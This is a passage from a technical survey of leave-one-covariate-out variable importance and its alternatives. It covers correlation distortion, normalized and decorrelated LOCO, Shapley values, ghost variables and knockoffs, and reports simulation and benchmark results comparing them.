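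To get a reduced model, the analyst deletes one column from both the labelled cases and the new ones, then reruns the network. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, showed that this makes exact LOCO practical even for a large network that would take far too long to retrain. The network has no settings to tune for each task, so the analyst largely avoids having to decide whether to retune the reduced model.

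The analyst still needs p + 1 runs, and each has to process the whole context again because deleting a column changes it. In such networks information passes between cases, so the computation can grow with the square of the number of cases. To make large data sets easier to handle, Rundel and colleagues suggest data valuation, which estimates how much each labelled case helps the predictions.

#### How well six learners recovered the true importance

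In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether LOCO with tabular foundation models recovers population importance. They compared TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 with three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net.

Their 48 scenarios combined 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 inputs, three levels of correlation (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four kinds of relationship. The outcome was a sum of linear effects, effects that began only above a threshold, various curves, or products of two inputs. The signal had four times the variance of the noise. All the inputs were normally distributed, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could calculate the population importance exactly.

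With 50 inputs, five were ordinary relevant inputs, each paired with one of five proxies. The proxies did not affect the outcome themselves, so their population importance was zero, but each was correlated with its partner when the correlation was set above zero. Another ten inputs formed five redundant pairs that affected the outcome only through each pair's average. The remaining 30 were unrelated to everything else.

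They generated 50 data sets for each scenario and used 2,000 further cases to measure the errors. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of variables with importance above zero that LOCO identified when it selected the correct number. The second is the rank correlation between estimated and true importance, excluding the unrelated inputs.

| Learner | Linear | Threshold | Curves | Products |
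|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.65 |
| LightGBM | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.68 |
| CatBoost | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.71 |
| Elastic net | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.37 / −0.08 |

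The foundation models ranked the variables better than the boosted trees did for all four relationships, and they also estimated relative importance better. For products, their typical error in a variable's share of the total importance was about 0.03, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for the boosted trees. The foundation models were little better at identifying which variables mattered. The elastic net did best on the linear relationship, as expected, but failed on products, where 288 of its 600 runs produced no usable ranking.

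Boosted trees did clearly better in one scenario, with products, 1,000 cases, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.9. They identified 75% of the variables on average, compared with 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2. Ten of the 15 variables with importance above zero in this scenario belong to redundant pairs. When one member of a pair is missing, the other supplies nearly all of its information. Each of the ten therefore has an importance of only about 4% of the noise variance, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

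Better predictions do not guarantee better importance scores. Averaged over the scenarios with products, the foundation models' excess error was 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40% to 55% for the boosted trees. Yet CatBoost identified slightly more of the relevant variables than either foundation model. This is possible because the excess errors of the full and reduced models can cancel.

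Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that reusing the full model's settings for the reduced models may have put the boosted trees at a disadvantage, since the foundation models need no tuning.

They did not retune the reduced models because doing so would have required too many fits. For one kind of boosted trees, the LOCO comparisons took about 62,400 fits across the whole study, and tuning once for each data set took another 120,000. Retuning every reduced model with the same search would have taken about 3.2 million.

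Computing time also limited the study. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tried only ten settings for each kind of boosted trees and halved the number of runs that TabPFN-3 averages for each prediction. When the data had 200 cases and 50 inputs, they computed LOCO scores for only ten of the 30 unrelated inputs. They describe repeated predictions as particularly compute-intensive for the foundation models, even though these models need no training. They did not compare running times, so their results do not show whether deleting a column from the context takes less time than refitting a set of boosted trees.

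## What correlated variables should score

Suppose a hospital's model uses two columns that contain the same blood-pressure readings. Refitting without one of them loses no accuracy because the other contains the same numbers. Both columns therefore have a LOCO importance of zero, however well blood pressure predicts the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect "correlation distortion" and consider it LOCO's one important drawback. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because population importance has the same distortion.

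In the running example, the importance of X₁ is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X₁ and X₂. It falls from 1 when the inputs are independent to 0.36 at a correlation of 0.8, 0.02 at 0.99 and 0 at 1, although the coefficient of X₁ stays at 1. The pair becomes more useful as the correlation rises, since removing both inputs raises the error by 2 + 2ρ, which is 2 when they are independent and 4 when they are identical.

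Two low scores therefore do not justify dropping both variables. At a correlation of 0.99, dropping X₁ raises the error from 1 to 1.02, but dropping both raises it to 4.98. An analyst can avoid this mistake by removing one variable at a time and recomputing the scores. Once X₁ is gone, the importance of X₂ is 3.96.

In the example, by contrast, permutation importance is 2 at every correlation. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives this difference between the two measures but does not argue that either is better.

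### When zero is the right score

A clinic that already records X₂ and is considering a test for X₁ needs to know how much the test would improve its predictions. At a correlation of 0.99, the improvement is 0.02, and a higher score would encourage the clinic to pay for information it already has. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, propose an alternative to LOCO but agree that LOCO suits decisions about which variables to select or acquire.

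Reyero Lobo and colleagues require, at minimum, that any importance measure give a variable a score of zero if, and only if, that variable carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs contain. Scores that meet this requirement can support variable selection with statistical guarantees. Exact copies would all score zero, so the framework assumes that no input is an exact function of the others. The analyst may have to remove duplicates first.

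A doctor might instead ask which biomarkers are associated with a disease, whether or not other biomarkers could replace them. Ewald and colleagues treat this as a separate question and stress that no single score can answer both. At a correlation of 0.99, X₁ alone could reduce the error by 3.96, compared with 3.98 for both inputs together, so calling it unrelated to the outcome would be wrong. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that a LOCO score of zero is "technically correct" for a duplicate variable, but they expect users to misread it to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on that variable.

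But "matters to the outcome" can mean that the best prediction changes when X₁ changes and X₂ stays the same, or that X₁ carries information about the outcome, even if X₂ carries it too. These meanings conflict when Y = X₂ + noise. X₁ is then a null variable, but if its correlation with X₂ is 0.8, it would still lower the error by 0.64 as the only input.

### Removing the pair together

The simplest remedy is to remove correlated variables as a group:

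group importance = error without the whole group − error of the full model.

In the running example, the pair's importance is 4.6 − 1 = 3.6. Computing it takes two fits, and an analyst who divides 100 inputs into 20 groups needs 21 fits instead of 101. But the analyst has to choose the groups, and the score doesn't show which members matter. For example, when Y = X₂ + noise, the pair's importance is 1, all of it due to X₂.

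Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the variable of interest, adding the input most correlated with it, recomputing the group's importance, and continuing until the group includes every input. In the example, the score for X₁ rises from 0.36 to 3.6 when X₂ joins, which shows that the two share most of their information. With 100 inputs, the full sequence for one variable requires fitting 99 reduced models.

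### Taking the correlation out of the score

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, ask what a variable's importance would be if it were independent of the other inputs but the outcome still depended on all of them in the same way. Write f₀(x, z) for the best full prediction, where x is the variable and z stands for the other inputs. Let f̄(z) be the average of f₀(x, z) over all values of x, ignoring their relationship with z. Then

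decorrelated LOCO = average of (f₀(x, z) − f̄(z))² over independent draws of x and z.

In the example, f₀ is x + z and f̄ is z, so the score is the variance of X₁, which is 1 whatever the correlation. The basic estimate needs only the full model, but it combines every observed value of the variable with every case's other inputs, so 1,000 cases require a million predictions per variable.

Many of these combinations are unrealistic, so the method extrapolates just as shuffling does. In a simulation by Verdinelli and Wasserman where one input was roughly three times the square of another, the estimated score was much too low. The score is also more sensitive than LOCO to errors in the full model. For the fitted model 0.9X₁ + 1.15X₂, the decorrelated score is 0.81 instead of 1, while LOCO with the fitted reduced model from the same example gives 0.354 instead of 0.36. Correcting this bias requires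 estimates of the inputs' probability densities, which are least reliable when the correlation is strong.

The 2021 paper therefore also considers simpler versions. One assumes the variable has a straight-line effect and estimates its slope from the same two residuals as the residual covariance test, which takes two fits per variable. Another drops every input whose correlation with the variable is above a cut-off, such as 0.5, and then applies ordinary LOCO. The paper calls this "somewhat ad-hoc", and the score can jump at the cut-off. In the running example, X₁ scores 0.75 at a correlation of exactly 0.5, because X₂ stays in the model. Just above 0.5, X₂ is dropped and the score rises to 2.25, because X₁ now gets credit for both variables.

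In 2024, Verdinelli and Wasserman called correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases. They recommended a slightly modified LOCO instead:

normalized LOCO = LOCO importance / variance of the variable that the other inputs leave unexplained.

In the example, this is 0.36/0.36 = 1, and in any linear model it equals the squared coefficient. Computing it requires one extra model per variable to predict that variable from the others, so 100 inputs take 201 fits in total.

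Correlation still makes the estimate less precise. With the best predictors and 1,000 test cases, the 95% margin of error for X₁ is about ±0.12 at a correlation of 0, ±0.21 at 0.8 and ±0.88 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, the score is zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it reasonable to say that the importance of an exact duplicate cannot be estimated, but acknowledge that this is a matter of opinion.

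Normalizing also means that LOCO no longer measures the rise in prediction error, and it makes the score depend on the variable's units. It can overcorrect when effects are curved. In the earlier example Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise, the normalized score for X₁ is 2 when the inputs are independent and 3.28 when their correlation is 0.8.

### Shapley values from refitted models

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to variables, it imagines adding them to a model one at a time and measures how much the error falls when each one enters. The Shapley value is a variable's average contribution over all possible orders:

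Shapley value of j = Σ [s!(p − s − 1)!/p!] × (error with S − error with S and j).

The sum is over every subset S of the inputs other than j, s is the number of inputs in S, and p is the total number of inputs. LOCO importance is j's contribution when it enters last.

In the running example, X₁ lowers the error from 4.6 to 1.36 if it enters first, a fall of 3.24, and from 1.36 to 1 if it enters second, a fall of 0.36. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.8. X₂ has the same value, so the two sum to the pair's importance of 3.6. At correlation ρ, each variable's Shapley value is 1 + ρ.

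Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define each input's Shapley value using the best predictor for each subset of inputs, and estimate it by refitting. For two inputs, this requires the same three models as LOCO, but for 100 inputs it would require about 10³⁰. They prove that sampling a number of subsets proportional to the number of cases is enough. The sampling favours very small and very large subsets, so many subsets are drawn repeatedly but need to be fitted only once.

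They applied the method to 4,000 records of intensive-care patients, using 37 variables to predict death in hospital. This required models for 119 subsets of the variables, compared with 38 for LOCO, and took two hours for each type of model. The minimum, average and maximum of the same measurement, which are highly correlated, tended to get similar scores. The rankings from boosted trees and neural networks had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for SHAP, a popular method that applies Shapley values to the predictions of one fitted model.

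### The dispute over Shapley's axioms

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a theorem. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total improvement from using all the variables.
- **Symmetry:** two variables that contribute equally to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a variable that contributes nothing to any subset scores zero.
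- **Linearity:** adding two measures of performance adds the corresponding scores.

Williamson and Feng conclude from these properties that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features". Shapley values give the same positive score to two duplicate covariates that each predict the outcome, whereas LOCO gives both zero.

Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values divide the shared signal between the variables, but doubt that this solves the problem. Suppose there are ten identical inputs and only X₁ has a non-zero coefficient, β. Each input then scores β²/10, so all of them may look unimportant. If X₁ instead has a coefficient of zero and the other nine have coefficients of 1, X₁ still gets a tenth of the signal's variance of 81, or 8.1. (The paper's formula gives 100, but the ten scores must add up to 81.) In the running example, raising the correlation from 0 to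 1 doubles the Shapley value of X₁ but lowers its LOCO score, although its coefficient stays the same.

They also question whether axioms for dividing a payout suit statistical models. Most subsets of the inputs make poor models, so it is unclear why a variable's contribution to them should count. It is also not obvious that importance should add up, especially when variables interact. They find a Shapley value of 7.2 hard to interpret, whereas a LOCO importance of 7.2 means that the error rises by 7.2 when the variable is removed.

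Defenders of Shapley values like that they always give a usable answer, since they are never negative and exist for any function with a finite variance. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argue that other ways of dividing variance among dependent inputs have conceptual problems that Shapley values avoid.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) answers the complaint that a variable the model ignores can receive credit. The dummy axiom concerns a variable's contributions to subsets of inputs, not whether it appears in the model. When Y = X₂ + noise and the correlation is 0.8, X₁ lowers the error by 0.64 if it enters first and by nothing if it enters second. Its score is the average, 0.32, which does not violate the axiom. This is mathematically correct but doesn't show that a model without X₂ is relevant to the analyst. The score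 makes sense for finding variables that carry information, but it would be misleading for choosing which variables to keep.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reject Shapley values for variable selection for this reason, but they do not accept that every score should be unaffected by correlation. In predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area contain much of the same information. Both should score lower if the aim is to measure each variable's unique contribution, but perhaps not if the aim is to measure how useful each is for prediction.

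### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues also share credit among correlated variables, without fitting a model for every subset. Their method converts the inputs into independent hidden variables, measures the importance of each, and then divides that importance among the original inputs.

In the running example, with Z₁ and Z₂ as independent standard normal variables, the conversion is

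X₁ = 0.89Z₁ + 0.45Z₂ and X₂ = 0.45Z₁ + 0.89Z₂.

The outcome is then 1.34Z₁ + 1.34Z₂ plus noise, so each hidden variable has an importance of 1.34², or 1.8. The method multiplies each hidden variable's importance by the squared rate at which X₁ changes with it, giving X₁ an importance of 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.8. For two normal inputs with variance 1 and a linear outcome, the result always equals the Shapley value. With more inputs or curved effects, the two can differ.

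The table gives each measure's score for X₁, except in the second row, which is for the pair. In the "null" column, Y = X₂ + noise and the correlation is 0.8.

| Measure | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 | Null | Models for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Removing the pair | 2 | 3.6 | 3.98 | 4 | 1 | 2 for one group |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not estimable | 0 | 1 |
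| Normalized LOCO | 1 | 1 | 1 | Not estimable | 0 | 201 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 | 0.32 | About 10³⁰, or a sample |
| Disentangled importance | 1 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 or 4 | 0.32 | 1, plus the conversion |

Disentangled importance can give exact duplicates a score of 2 or 4 each, depending on the conversion. Extending the formula above to a correlation of 1 splits the signal between two hidden variables and gives each duplicate a score of 2. Du and colleagues instead put the whole signal into one hidden variable, which gives each duplicate the full 4. They acknowledge that changing the conversion changes what the score measures, and recommend reporting the choice. The conversion can also be hard to estimate with many inputs and few cases.

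Du and colleagues tested disentangled importance on 2,000 simulated cases with ten inputs and an outcome of 5X₁ plus noise, using random forests. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.8, so the true disentangled scores are 17 for X₁ and 8 for X₂, and the true LOCO importance of X₁ is 9. Disentangled importance, Shapley values and decorrelated LOCO all gave X₁ at least 16. Only disentangled importance and Shapley values also gave X₂ a substantial score, which Du and colleagues consider an advantage because X₂ is informative about the outcome. A researcher looking for the variables in the formula would consider X₂ a false positive.

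Normalized LOCO should have been 25 at any correlation, but it fell when the correlation was high. Verdinelli and Wasserman had found the same bias with random forests, and reduced it by first fitting a linear regression and then training the forest on the residuals.

Du and colleagues also analysed the data on 611 HIV viruses that Williamson and colleagues used. The highest-scoring groups of features were the sites that vary together with the antibody's binding sites, sites linked to sugar molecules that affect the antibody, and the binding sites themselves. These groups are correlated, so their high scores do not mean a model needs all three.

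## Do the cheaper methods agree with refitting in experiments?

A method that avoids refitting can still agree with it on the importance scores, on the ranking of the variables or only on which variables to select. In the running example, shuffling scores X₁ and X₂ at 2 each, random draws at 0.72 and refitting at 0.36, so the three methods agree on the ranking but not on the scores. Similar prediction errors after selection are even weaker evidence of agreement, because two different sets of variables can predict equally well.

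In simulations with linear effects, ghost variables and conditional draws mostly ranked the inputs in the same order as LOCO. The methods disagreed when the replacement values did not reflect how the inputs depended on each other, or when the refitted models were unstable. Studies of variable selection also found that a method can disagree with LOCO and still choose better variables.

### Ten inputs and three algorithms

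The statisticians who proposed ghost variables tested them on Hooker and Mentch's simulation, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten inputs and the first two can have a correlation of 0.9. They generated 50 data sets, each with 2,000 training and 1,000 test cases. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network, and compared the average rank that each importance measure gave each input.

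The two correlated inputs are the most useful for comparing the methods. Both have a coefficient of 1, but each contains most of the other's information, so each has a population importance of only about 0.017. That is slightly below the 0.021 of the input with a coefficient of 0.5, and far below the 0.083 of the three independent inputs with a coefficient of 1. Shuffling in a correct linear model would give all five inputs with a coefficient of 1 the same score, 0.17.

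With linear regression and the forest, ghost variables ranked the inputs much as LOCO did. So did knockoffs and draws from the true conditional distribution, which is known in a simulation, but shuffling gave a ranking unlike LOCO's.

LOCO and ghost variables agreed less closely for the neural network. A likely reason is that training runs vary by chance, which affects LOCO but not ghost variables. Each network used was the best of ten, but a difference of 0.004 in the networks' errors is enough to reverse the order of inputs with importances of 0.017 and 0.021.

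For linear regression, theory predicts the agreement. The forest and the network are a harder test, but the outcome was still linear in every input, which is the case where ghost variables work best. In the earlier example Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise, X₁ has an importance of 1.18 under refitting and 1.31 with a ghost variable. An independent third input with a coefficient of 1.1 would have an importance of 1.21 by either method, so it would rank above X₁ under refitting and below it with ghost variables.

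Two methods that misplace inputs at random can also have the same average ranks over 50 data sets and still rank the inputs differently in each one. This matters because an analyst usually has only one data set.

### When the inputs depend on each other along a curve

In another version of the simulation, the first two inputs lay close to two opposite quarter circles. Each nearly determined the other, but their correlation was only about 0.64, so a linear regression of one on the other would leave about 60% of the variance unexplained.

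When the ghost variables were fitted with smooth curves instead of straight lines, their rankings stayed close to LOCO's, especially for the forest. Knockoffs that reproduced only the means and covariances of the inputs gave rankings about midway between those of LOCO and shuffling. Shuffling ranked the two dependent inputs above the three independent ones with the same coefficient.

Ghost variables did well here because the statisticians knew that the relationship was curved. With a correct linear model of the outcome, ghost variables from a linear regression would have given each of the two inputs an importance of about 0.07 instead of the true value of about 0.001. That would have ranked them above the inputs with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8. With real data, the analyst has to check how well the other inputs predict the variable.

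### A hundred inputs

The same statisticians also simulated 100 normally distributed inputs in three groups, with a noise variance of 1. The table gives the theoretical scores for one input from each group.

| Inputs | Coefficient | Population importance | Score from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 independent, variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 45 with correlations of 0.95, variance 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 2 |
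| 50 independent, variance 4 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.08 |

The experiment used 100 data sets, each with 1,000 training cases and 500 test cases, and again compared average ranks. With linear regression, ghost variables and LOCO gave similar rankings. Shuffling gave a different ranking from both, as expected from the table. Knockoffs ranked the first group highest but reversed the order of the other two. The population importances of those two groups differ by only 0.011, so slightly inaccurate knockoffs could reverse their order.

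With the lasso, the ghost variables' ranks for the second and third groups matched LOCO's less closely. But LOCO's ranking was itself a poor measure of importance here. It gave the first two groups similar average ranks, only slightly above the third, although an input in the first group has about five times the population importance of one in the second. If each refit chose its own penalty by cross-validation, chance changes in the penalty may have made the groups harder to distinguish.

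LOCO took 1,327 seconds, ghost variables 220, knockoffs 54 and shuffling 36. Ghost variables were about six times as fast as LOCO, even though their time covers two versions of the score.

The speed advantage of ghost variables over LOCO depends on the model. In a separate timing test with ten inputs, LOCO was faster for linear regression but much slower for a random forest. Drawing from estimated conditional distributions took far longer than using ghost variables, because a neural network had to learn 14 parameters of each input's distribution rather than only its average.

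Ghost variables and LOCO also both miss the joint importance of the second group in this simulation. They score an input from that group about as highly as one from the third, but removing all 45 inputs in the second group would raise the error by 1,926, compared with 2 for all 50 in the third. The statisticians therefore proposed a "relevance matrix", which averages the products of the prediction changes from each pair of ghost variables, to help identify inputs that matter together.

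### Do the scores themselves agree?

In the timing test, the ghost variables' scores were similar to LOCO's and typically about 70% of the scores from random draws. With a perfect model and correct draws, that figure should have been 50%.

An imperfect model can explain the difference. Suppose an independent input has a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 1, but the fitted model gives it a coefficient of 0.6 and is otherwise accurate. Refitting and the ghost variable both raise the error by 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A random draw raises it by 1 + 0.6² − 0.4² = 1.2, so the ratio is 70%. Halving the random draw's score gives 0.6, which is too low. Draws from a distribution that is too narrow could also produce a ratio of 70%, so the ratio alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

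The main benchmark in the *xplainfi* paper compares software packages that run the same method, and leaves LOCO out. But Burk and colleagues also give an example that uses LOCO, knockoffs and shuffling with random forests. The data have 5,000 cases, with Y = 2X₁ + X₃ + noise. X₂ and X₄ are null variables, and the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.8.

| Variable | Population importance | LOCO | Knockoffs | Shuffling |
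|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.44 | 0.75 | 3.06 | 6.67 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| X₃ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

All three methods rank X₁ first and X₃ second. LOCO and knockoffs also roughly agree on relative importance, scoring X₁ 1.5 and 1.6 times as high as X₃, while shuffling scores it 3.7 times as high. The absolute values are harder to compare because LOCO's scores fall outside the software's own confidence intervals (1.05 to 1.29 for X₁). The software may report the median difference in squared error but build the interval around another summary. Reporting the median would also explain why LOCO's scores are only about half of the population importance, since a few large errors pull the mean well above the median.

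LOCO and knockoffs differ most clearly on the null variables. After correction for multiple testing, LOCO's p-values were 2 × 10⁻⁸ for X₂ and 2 × 10⁻³³ for X₄, so both appeared highly significant. The knockoff test gave 0.11 and 0.40.

A default setting probably caused LOCO's false positives. The forest software chooses each split from a random subset of the inputs, and the default subset size is the square root of the number of inputs, rounded down. The full model has four inputs and so considers two at each split, but a reduced model has three and considers only one. Each tree in the reduced forest must therefore split on a randomly chosen input, which can raise the error whichever variable is missing. This is the kind of unfairness that critics of nested comparisons suspect, and tuning the setting separately for each forest would be one way to address it.

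A talk by Reyero Lobo (2025), *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance*, compares refitting with conditional permutation more directly. The simulated outcome combined linear effects with a squared effect and a product of inputs, and the full model explained 99% of its variance. LOCO and conditional permutation gave similar scores to an input with a linear effect.

In the talk, Reyero Lobo judged the refitting methods to have poorer statistical properties on the bicycle-rental data, where the model explained 89% of the variance. Another experiment added an artificial null variable to breast-cancer data and varied its correlation with the real inputs. Conditional permutation gave the null variable zero importance, and a version that uses a Wilcoxon test found relevant variables while controlling false positives. Reyero Lobo helped develop that version, so an independent comparison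 would be stronger evidence.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that measures with the same population target tend to give consistent rankings, even if one refits the model and another replaces the variable. Ordinary and conditional permutation both replace the variable, but they can rank variables differently because their targets differ. LazyVI and warm starts have the same target as refitting, and in simulations by the methods' developers, they gave scores close to those from refitting.

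### Selecting variables from real data

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of selecting variables, including LOCO and random choice, on 71 real data sets. Each method had an hour to choose a fixed number of variables, and five kinds of model then used these variables to predict the outcome. The benchmark tried five subset sizes for each data set, with three random seeds, for 79,875 runs in total.

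LOCO refitted boosted trees once without each variable and selected the variables with the highest scores. In the table, improvement is the reduction in prediction error compared with choosing the same number of variables at random. Stability measures how similar the selections were across 25 resamples of the data, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical selections. For the last column, Schäfer and colleagues added one noise variable for every two real ones and measured the share of selected variables that were real.

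| Method | Improvement | Seconds per 1,000 inputs | Stability | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest importance | 26.2% | 45 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| One-variable F-test | 22.8% | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Lasso | 20.9% | 2,371 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| LOCO | 13.0% | 6,305 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Backward elimination | 11.4% | 27,019 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Random choice | 0% | 0.006 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The F-test here examines each variable on its own, unlike the F-test for nested regressions. The random-forest measure adds up how much the splits on a variable improve the trees' fit to the training data, without shuffling any values.

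Apart from random choice, only two methods had a smaller improvement than LOCO. Random-forest importance, a single decision tree and the elastic net were significantly better than LOCO in a test of average ranks, but the one-variable F-test was not. LOCO was also the least stable method apart from random choice.

The time limit explains part of this. LOCO exceeded it in 23.5% of runs, and in 7.5% of runs the benchmark filled in missing scores at random. When Schäfer and colleagues repeated one seed without the random scores, LOCO's improvement fell from 11.6% to 10.1%, so the random scores were not lowering its result.

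LOCO scores are also poorly suited to choosing several variables at once. Suppose X₁ and X₂ in the running example have a correlation of 0.99, and an independent input X₃ also affects the outcome. X₁ and X₂ each have an importance of 0.02, and X₃ has an importance of 0.05, so an analyst who can keep only one input and follows the LOCO scores will keep X₃. The best attainable error is then 4.98, compared with 1.07 if the analyst keeps X₁. A one-variable F-test would choose correctly, because it measures what an input contributes by itself.

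The problem is worse when there are far more variables than cases. One of the data sets contains 12,600 gene measurements from 102 patients. Removing one gene should hardly affect a model that has thousands of others, so the LOCO scores may mostly reflect noise from refitting and fail to distinguish a real gene with many substitutes from a noise column.

These results don't show whether the cheaper methods agree with LOCO, because the benchmark did not compare importance scores or measure how much the selections overlapped. It also did not include permutation importance, conditional permutation or ghost variables. Zheng and Raskutti likewise compared the methods on real data by prediction error after selection.

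### Scoring the terms of an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose terms, such as a tumour's volume multiplied by its logarithm, and estimates their weights by least squares. It scores each term by setting its weight to zero, keeping the other weights fixed and measuring how much the error rises on validation data. It then keeps the six highest-scoring terms, refits the weights and repeats the cycle with new terms from the language model.

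For a term that averages zero, setting the weight to zero is the same as mean substitution, so it overstates the importance of correlated terms compared with refitting. A term with a nonzero average can get an inflated score even if it is uncorrelated with the other terms. If a term has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, removing it without refitting raises the error by 3² + 1 = 10. If the equation has an intercept, refitting would adjust it to make up for the lost average, so the error would rise by at most 1.

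Saveliev and colleagues nevertheless report that their selection remains reliable when the candidate terms are strongly correlated. This is plausible because a score only needs to rank the right terms in the top six. If two terms are nearly identical and both have large weights, scoring without refitting tends to keep both and waste a place, whereas selecting the top six by LOCO could drop both.

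They judge the resulting equations mainly by prediction error. Two scoring methods could disagree widely about each term's importance and still lead to equally accurate equations, because the final fit discards the scores and re-estimates the weights.
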